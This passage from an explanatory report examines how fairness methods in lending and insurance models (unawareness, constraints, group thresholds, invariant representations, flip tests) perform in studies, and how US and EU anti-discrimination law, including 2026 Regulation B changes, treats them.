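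Their regression takes the estimated group as an input, alongside the adjusted features. Since the estimate comes from other columns, switching the recorded sex doesn't change it. A model can therefore use an explicit estimate of each applicant's sex and still have a flip rate of zero.

### Credit scoring

Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, studied 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, 15.2% of which ended in default within a year. Under a logistic regression without sensitive attributes, applicants from the disadvantaged group received favourable decisions at 67% of the rate of other applicants (a disparate-impact ratio of 0.67). Among applicants with good outcomes, the disadvantaged group's rate was 16.5 percentage points lower (an equal-opportunity difference of −0.165).

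Reweighing raised the ratio to 0.85 and reduced the AUC by 0.011. Adversarial training raised the ratio to 0.84 and produced an AUC of 0.765.

| Model | AUC | Disparate-impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression without sensitive attributes | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network without mitigation | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Adversarial training | 0.765 | 0.84 |

The adversarially trained model was more accurate and closer to parity than the unaware logistic regression. The neural network's results show that the gap can widen as accuracy improves, perhaps because a more flexible model makes better use of proxies. A bank that deletes the sensitive columns and then switches to a more accurate model could therefore widen the gap.

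Alcarva concludes that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is weaker than people assume. That conclusion is reasonable for this lender, but the ratio counts only favourable decisions, so it doesn't show whether the additional approvals went to people who would repay.

### Fair regression without the attribute at prediction

In Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues' *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026), "unaware" includes models that used the attribute in training, as in the second row of the table of designs. The paper concerns numerical predictions such as grades. It looks for the function $f$ that minimises

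$$E\big[(f(X)-\mu(X))^2\big]+\lambda\times\text{unfairness}(f)$$

The first term keeps $f$ close to the unaware prediction $\mu(X)$, and the second penalises differences between the groups' distributions of predictions. The best solution depends on $\mu(x)$ and on how strongly the features point to one group or the other:

$$\Delta(x)=\frac{P(A=1\mid x)}{P(A=1)}-\frac{P(A=0\mid x)}{P(A=0)}$$

This is the quantity that moved the lender's cut-off. With $A=1$ for men, the earlier rule is the same as $\mu(x)>0.5+0.0375\,\Delta(x)$.

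The algorithm, FAUST, uses optimal transport to pair people whose features point to different groups, then moves their predictions closer together. Suppose two paired people have predictions of 0.7 and 0.5, and $\Delta$ is 1 for one and −1 for the other. One of the paper's two penalties grows with the squared distance between predictions. With this penalty, a weight of $\lambda=1$ moves the predictions to about 0.63 and 0.57, and they converge on 0.6 as $\lambda$ increases. If one person's features are more revealing, that person's prediction moves further. The other penalty depends only on whether the predictions differ, so it either makes them equal or leaves both unchanged.

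Generali Lince and colleagues also tested a simpler approach that guesses each person's group and applies the correction for that group. On simulated data, this left the groups' predictions about as far apart as before, because wrong guesses shifted people's predictions in the wrong direction. On the law school data and on crime rates in 1,994 US communities, FAUST matched or beat two earlier methods that don't need $A$ at prediction. With the squared-distance penalty, its balance of error and unfairness was close to that of versions given the true attribute. The unconstrained baseline they start from estimates $\mu(x)$ from $X$ alone, so it is truly unaware.

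### When a constraint penalises the people it is meant to help

A constrained model without $A$ as an input can only help people who look like members of the disadvantaged group. In the lending example, the constrained model rejects a woman with a 52% chance of repaying if her other features suggest only a 10% chance that she is a woman, because her cut-off is then 53%. The unaware model would have approved her. The constrained model approves a man with a 40% chance of repaying if his other features suggest a 90% chance that he is a woman, because his cut-off is then 37%.

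Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) demonstrated this with simulated hiring data in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* Employers had hired on experience alone, and men averaged 11 years of experience while women averaged 5. The records also included hair length. Constraining the gap between men's and women's hiring rates led the model to favour long hair. It then hired men and women at nearly equal rates, but it rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience and hired some long-haired men whose experience alone would not have been enough.

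Lipton and colleagues repeated the test on about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Because faculty had accepted men and women at almost the same rate, the researchers added bias by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections. The other features predicted sex only weakly, with an AUC of 0.59. In the held-out half of the data, the constraint turned 43 acceptances into rejections, including those of 5 women.

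The constraint was meant to help women, and it raised their acceptance rate from 71.4% to 77.6% of men's, but a few women, five in all, lost their places because of it. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds a concern about incentives. Such a model would favour applicants in subfields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in male-dominated ones such as machine learning. It could therefore penalise a woman for entering a field with few women.

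Lipton and colleagues recommend group-specific thresholds instead. As in the college admissions example, a model that can't see the group can at best match the choices a lender would make by ranking each group separately. Thresholds also keep applicants in the right order within each group. A lender can lower the threshold for women without raising the one for men, so no woman loses out.

On five public datasets, they compared an unaware model, a fairness-constrained model that did not take $A$ as an input, and group-specific thresholds that matched the constrained model's accuracy. The table gives the protected group's rate of positive predictions as a percentage of the other group's.

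| Data and attribute | Unaware | Constrained | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income, sex | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Bank marketing, marital status | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit default, sex | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee turnover, marital status | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer turnover, marital status | 49% | 84% | 100% |

The constraint made the ratio slightly worse in two of the five datasets. On the credit data it also reduced accuracy from 82% to 74%. Some of this is due to the algorithm, which limits the correlation between $A$ and the model's score because the gap in decisions is harder to optimise. A better algorithm might have come closer to parity. But the argument for thresholds doesn't depend on the algorithm, because it applies to every model without $A$ as an input.

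A practical disadvantage of thresholds is that the lender must know each applicant's group and openly hold the groups to different standards. Lipton and colleagues consider the openness an advantage because policymakers can debate a pair of thresholds more easily than a setting inside a training algorithm. Someone who objects to judging applicants by their sex might still prefer the constrained model, but the same objection applies if that model bases its decisions on a guess at their sex.

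Constrained training also gives companies an incentive to collect proxies. A column that predicts sex but not repayment is useless to an ordinary model, but a constrained model can use it to identify more of the women it must approve to meet the constraint. With perfect proxies, the constrained model can reproduce the group-specific thresholds exactly and would still pass a flip test.

### Removing group information from a model's internal representation

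Some methods go further than limiting the gap in predictions and try to remove all information about $A$ from a network's representation, the numbers it computes from the inputs before its final prediction. In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue that removing this information can create new bias.

If the representation has the same distribution in both groups, so do the predictions, and the model satisfies demographic parity. This forces errors when the true rates differ. Suppose that 60% of one group and 30% of the other would repay, and the model approves 45% of each. It must then reject good borrowers amounting to at least 15% of the first group, and approve bad borrowers amounting to at least 15% of the second. In general, if $e_0$ and $e_1$ are the two groups' error rates and $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are their true rates of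 good outcomes,

$$e_0+e_1\ge|\pi_0-\pi_1|$$

Parikh and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. To create large differences between the groups, they removed half of the positive examples from the group that had fewer. None of their models took $A$ as an input, so the "ERM" baseline is unaware. The table shows the results for Dutch census data, where the task is to predict whether someone has a prestigious occupation. Gaps are in percentage points.

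| Model | AUC | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | 0.90 | 30 | 5 |
| Group information removed | 0.71 | 1 | 31 |
| Group information removed within each outcome | 0.89 | 27 | 3 |

Removing the information almost eliminated the parity gap, but the model became much less accurate and the equalized odds gap grew sixfold. The method in the last row makes the representation similar only among people with the same outcome. This allows for real differences in outcomes and lowered the equalized odds gap with hardly any loss of accuracy.

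The pattern was less consistent elsewhere. Removing all group information widened the equalized odds gap in four of the seven tasks and narrowed it in the other three (COMPAS and both X-ray tasks). This kind of training can therefore create a new gap, but a developer would have to measure whether it does in a particular case. The artificial difference between groups probably made the damage larger than it would be in the original data.

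Demographic parity is easier to defend when the recorded outcomes are biased. If the 60% and 30% above reflected prejudiced record-keeping and both groups actually repaid equally often, demographic parity would correct for that bias, and much of the measured loss of accuracy would be spurious. The within-outcome method would be the worse choice in that case, because it relies on the biased records to determine which people had the same outcome.

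Parikh and colleagues distinguish a representation that carries no information about $A$ from a model that gives the same prediction when only $A$ changes. A flip test checks the second property. Requiring the model's representation to carry no information about $A$ as well can mean treating similar patients from different groups differently, based on what the other features reveal about their group.

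### Choosing a method by its goal

| Goal | Suitable method | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Keep $A$ out of the model's inputs | Unaware model, or a constrained model without $A$ as an input | A complete list of inputs |
| Equal approval rates with the fewest errors | Group-specific thresholds | $A$ for every applicant |
| Equal approval rates without asking applicants for $A$ | Training under a demographic parity constraint | $A$ in the training data |
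| Equal error rates | Training under an equalized odds constraint | Reliable recorded outcomes |
| Remove the direct effect of $A$ from biased outcomes | Averaged model $h(x)$ | $A$ in the training data |
| Counterfactual fairness | Predictor built from a causal model | Correct causal assumptions |

A lender that has $A$ in its training data should measure the unaware model's gaps between groups before adding a constraint. If the features carry no information about $A$, a demographic parity constraint has no gap to close. If there is a gap, the lender can train models with several limits on the gap and measure how much each limit reduces accuracy. It should also count how many members of the disadvantaged group each model would reject that the unaware model accepted, since that number can't be read from the overall gap.

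Constraining the gap between groups doesn't make a model counterfactually fair, as Robertson and colleagues found when they tested exponentiated gradient reduction.

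## Does the law require the attribute to be left out?

US and EU law often forbid a company to use a sensitive attribute as an input, but leaving it out doesn't always protect the company from a discrimination claim. The rules also differ depending on whether the company collects the attribute, uses it only in training, gives it to the model as an input, or uses it to audit the finished model. A US mortgage lender, for example, must ask applicants for their race and sex but can't use either to score them.

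### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating people differently because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, harming one group through a neutral practice without justification. A company whose model takes race as an input risks a disparate-treatment claim however good the model's results are, so it has a strong reason to delete the column. Disparate impact depends on the results, so deleting the column doesn't rule out a disparate-impact claim.

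The Supreme Court established disparate-impact liability in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about job requirements that excluded Black workers and had no proven connection to the work. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which a trucking company rejected women because of a test, with no evidence that the test was related to the job. Many of the women had already done such work successfully. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which Burrows chaired from 2021 to 2025, won relief for them in 2021. Changing the sex on an applicant's form would presumably not have changed her test result, so a flip test would have missed the problem.

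Federal agencies used to apply the same reasoning to software. The Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), issued with other agencies, warned that automated systems can produce discriminatory outcomes by correlating data with protected classes. In April 2025, President Trump reversed this policy in an executive order that told agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

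### Credit scoring under Regulation B

Credit law has moved furthest towards requiring the attribute to be left out. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, religion, age and several other characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Act through Regulation B. Under the official commentary, a statistical credit score may include age, as long as it doesn't count an elderly applicant's age against them, but it may not include any other prohibited characteristic as a variable. This rules out most models that use a sensitive attribute, and almost certainly the separate cut-offs for men and women that Lipton and colleagues recommend.

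Until July 2026, Regulation B also had an "effects test", its name for disparate impact. A practice that hurt one group disproportionately could be illegal even if the lender meant no harm. The lender could defend it by showing a legitimate business need, but not if a less harmful practice would meet that need just as well.

The last condition could be a problem for an unaware model. At the European lender that Alcarva studied, reweighing the training data brought the two groups' approval rates much closer together than unawareness did, and barely reduced the AUC. If that lender had been subject to the effects test, a rejected applicant could have argued that the reweighed model met the business need about as well.

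The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the effects test, effective July 21, 2026, and the regulation now states that the test does not apply under the Act. Neutral criteria are still illegal if they act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on protected characteristics. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) notes that lenders who adopt such proxies still face claims of intentional disparate treatment.

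A lender would therefore still break the law by using a model it designed to reject applicants because their shopping history suggests they are women. If ordinary training produced the same rule without anyone intending it, the applicants would have no claim under this Act, according to the CFPB's reading.

The CFPB bases its reading on the credit law's wording. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions and covering it fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act, for example, forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, but the credit law has no comparable phrase.

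Opponents point out that the same decision also recognised disparate-impact claims under a section of the Fair Housing Act that lacks such language. The CFPB replies that this section includes an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless without disparate-impact liability, and that the credit law has no equivalent. Opponents also cite a 1976 Senate report stating that courts were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB considers the report too weak to outweigh the text.

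The CFPB's argument is plausible, but accepting it means discounting that report and decades of contrary interpretation, including a decision by the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court. The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on the question, and since 2024 courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB.

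Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, D.C. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit on October 29, 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

### Where disparate impact still applies

The CFPB's rule doesn't change other laws. The National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the rule, notes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act. The federal housing department has proposed repealing its own regulation on such claims, but it can't overturn the Supreme Court decision that allows them. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, borrowers may be able to use state law instead.

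In September 2026, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states published *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, which argues that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite laws passed by Congress or change protections under state law. It describes disparate-impact liability as enforceable and constitutional. The guidance creates no new obligations, but it warns lenders that these states still intend to enforce the existing ones.

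Federal enforcement has shrunk in other fields too. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reports that the Federal Trade Commission has stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims. In June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race to avoid liability (CBS News, *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers*).

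Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute. Burrows also disputes the opinion's reasoning. Employment law protects every racial group and both sexes, and it forbids only unjustified disparate impact, so an employer can keep a job-related requirement if no less discriminatory alternative exists.

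A national lender therefore can't rely on unawareness alone. The same car-loan model might comply with the CFPB's reading of federal law and still violate a state's disparate-impact law.

### Collecting the attribute and auditing with it

Regulation B generally prohibits lenders from asking applicants about race, religion, national origin or sex, with exceptions for monitoring mortgage lending and for "self-tests" of a lender's own compliance. The 2026 changes left these restrictions in place. A lender still can't use information it collected for a self-test to judge anyone's creditworthiness.

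Many lenders outside the mortgage market therefore have no record of applicants' race, and estimate it from other information when they audit their models. Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could continue this practice, known as proxy analysis. The CFPB declined, saying that adequate guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. It didn't prohibit the practice, but lenders now have less reason to look for gaps between racial groups and no official assurance about how to do so.

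According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a second rule, issued in May 2026, removed prices and reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans. Researchers and other outside auditors won't be able to use those reports to check whether two groups of business owners pay different interest rates. By contrast, the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states recommend that organisations collect data to make sure their practices are fair.

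### Using the attribute only in training

Training under a fairness constraint can use the attribute even if the model doesn't receive it as an input when making predictions. Whether this counts as disparate treatment is disputed.

People who consider it lawful can argue that an applicant's own sex never affects her result, since a man with the same record would get the same decision. They can also cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. The Court held that New Haven had discriminated when it threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of the racial make-up of those who did well, but training a model is arguably more like designing an exam than discarding its results. Under disparate-impact law, companies are also expected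 to consider less harmful alternatives, which is hard without comparing how each one affects different groups.

The opposing argument is that the model may still treat people according to their sex, but less openly. In the earlier lending example, the constrained model's cut-off fell as an applicant's other features made it more likely that the applicant was a woman. Lipton and colleagues object to such methods partly for this reason.

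Regulation B's new wording strengthens this objection because it covers proxies that lenders intend to use for "advantaging" people as well as disadvantaging them. A lender that deliberately trains a model to approve more women by using features that reveal sex could fall within that wording. The CFPB also argues that disparate-impact liability pushes lenders to balance outcomes by race, which it considers constitutionally suspect. Some opponents of the rule reply that credit isn't a contest for a fixed number of places, so helping one applicant needn't hurt another. That is true of many loans, but a constrained model can reject people it would otherwise have accepted, as happened in Lipton and colleagues' admissions experiment.

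The strength of these arguments depends on the method. A lender that trains several unaware models, audits them and chooses an equally accurate one with a smaller gap has a fairly strong defence, since none of the models was trained using the attribute. The averaged model $h(x)$ was trained using the attribute, but only to stop other features from acting as proxies for it. Yang and Dobbie's remedies for pretrial algorithms use race for much the same purpose. A demographic parity constraint is harder to defend when the features predict sex well, because the model can then come close to applying a separate cut-off to each sex.

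In practice, a lender that is not allowed to ask for applicants' race has no recorded race to train on, and training on data from a self-test could violate the limits on using that data. If the lender estimates race instead, a court may see the estimate as evidence that it meant to use proxies.

### Insurance prices and sensitive data in the European Union

EU law similarly distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Neither requires proof of intent to discriminate.

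Using some neutral-looking inputs can count as direct discrimination. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused a job for that reason. A hiring model that rejected applicants for being pregnant could therefore discriminate directly even if it never received their sex.

The best-known EU case on pricing is *Test-Achats* (2011). A 2004 directive banned differences between men's and women's individual premiums, but let countries exempt insurers that had accurate statistics showing that sex affected risk. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the exemption, effective December 21, 2012. Insurers could then no longer charge young men more for car insurance because of their sex, even with strong evidence that young men have more accidents.

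The ruling didn't require insurers to delete customers' sex from their records. The European Commission's guidelines allow them to collect this information and use it to assess risk across a whole portfolio. Insurers may also use factors that correlate with sex, such as engine size, if these are risk factors in their own right.

Averaging fits that condition better than dropping the column does. In Lindholm and colleagues' smoking example, both methods charge a man and a woman with the same record the same premium. But dropping sex adds a charge for smokers that comes from the link between smoking and sex, and an insurer would struggle to justify that charge by the risk of smoking. The model trained with sex may therefore be easier to defend than the one trained without it.

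The EU's general data protection law restricts the collection and use of especially sensitive data, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, though not sex or age. Article 10(5) of the AI Act of 2024 makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or for scoring individuals' credit. They may process such data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and if other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't work. They must restrict access to the data, not pass it on, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

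The word "correct" suggests that the exception could cover constrained training as well as auditing. The exception doesn't suit a model that needs everyone's ethnicity as a routine input, because the provider has to delete the data. Permission to process the data also doesn't determine whether the resulting model discriminates.

In its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. Under that proposal, a car insurer could qualify even though car insurance isn't on the Act's high-risk list.

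The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination. Ceccon and colleagues complain that the Act doesn't define how to do this or how much effort is enough. Deleting the sensitive column is unlikely to be enough, because the provider would still have to examine the other columns.

### A zero flip rate as legal evidence

A zero flip rate is useful evidence that a company didn't give its model the attribute as an input, but each doctrine also involves other questions.

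| Doctrine | What a zero flip rate supports | What else matters |
|---|---|---|
| US disparate treatment | The recorded attribute didn't directly change the tested decisions | Whether the company chose or used proxies intentionally |
| US disparate impact | Nothing about the size of the gap | Results by group, business need and less harmful alternatives |
| EU direct discrimination | The recorded attribute didn't directly change the tested decisions | Whether an input such as pregnancy is inseparable from the attribute |
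| EU indirect discrimination | Nothing about the size of the disadvantage | Results by group, and whether the rule is appropriate and necessary |

A flip rate above zero doesn't always prove that a model is illegal. A US credit score may legally change when the tester changes an applicant's age, as long as elderly applicants don't score lower because of their age. For age, the tester therefore needs to know the direction of each change as well as the number of flips. If changing race or sex changes a credit decision, and the tester has ruled out random noise, the lender will find it much harder to defend the model.

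When a dispute is about whether a company used a proxy intentionally, the company's records are likely to be better evidence than the flip rate. Suppose a lender adds applicants' shopping history to its model. The flip rate would be zero whether the lender did so because the data predicted repayment or because it revealed which applicants were women, but emails might show which reason the lender had.
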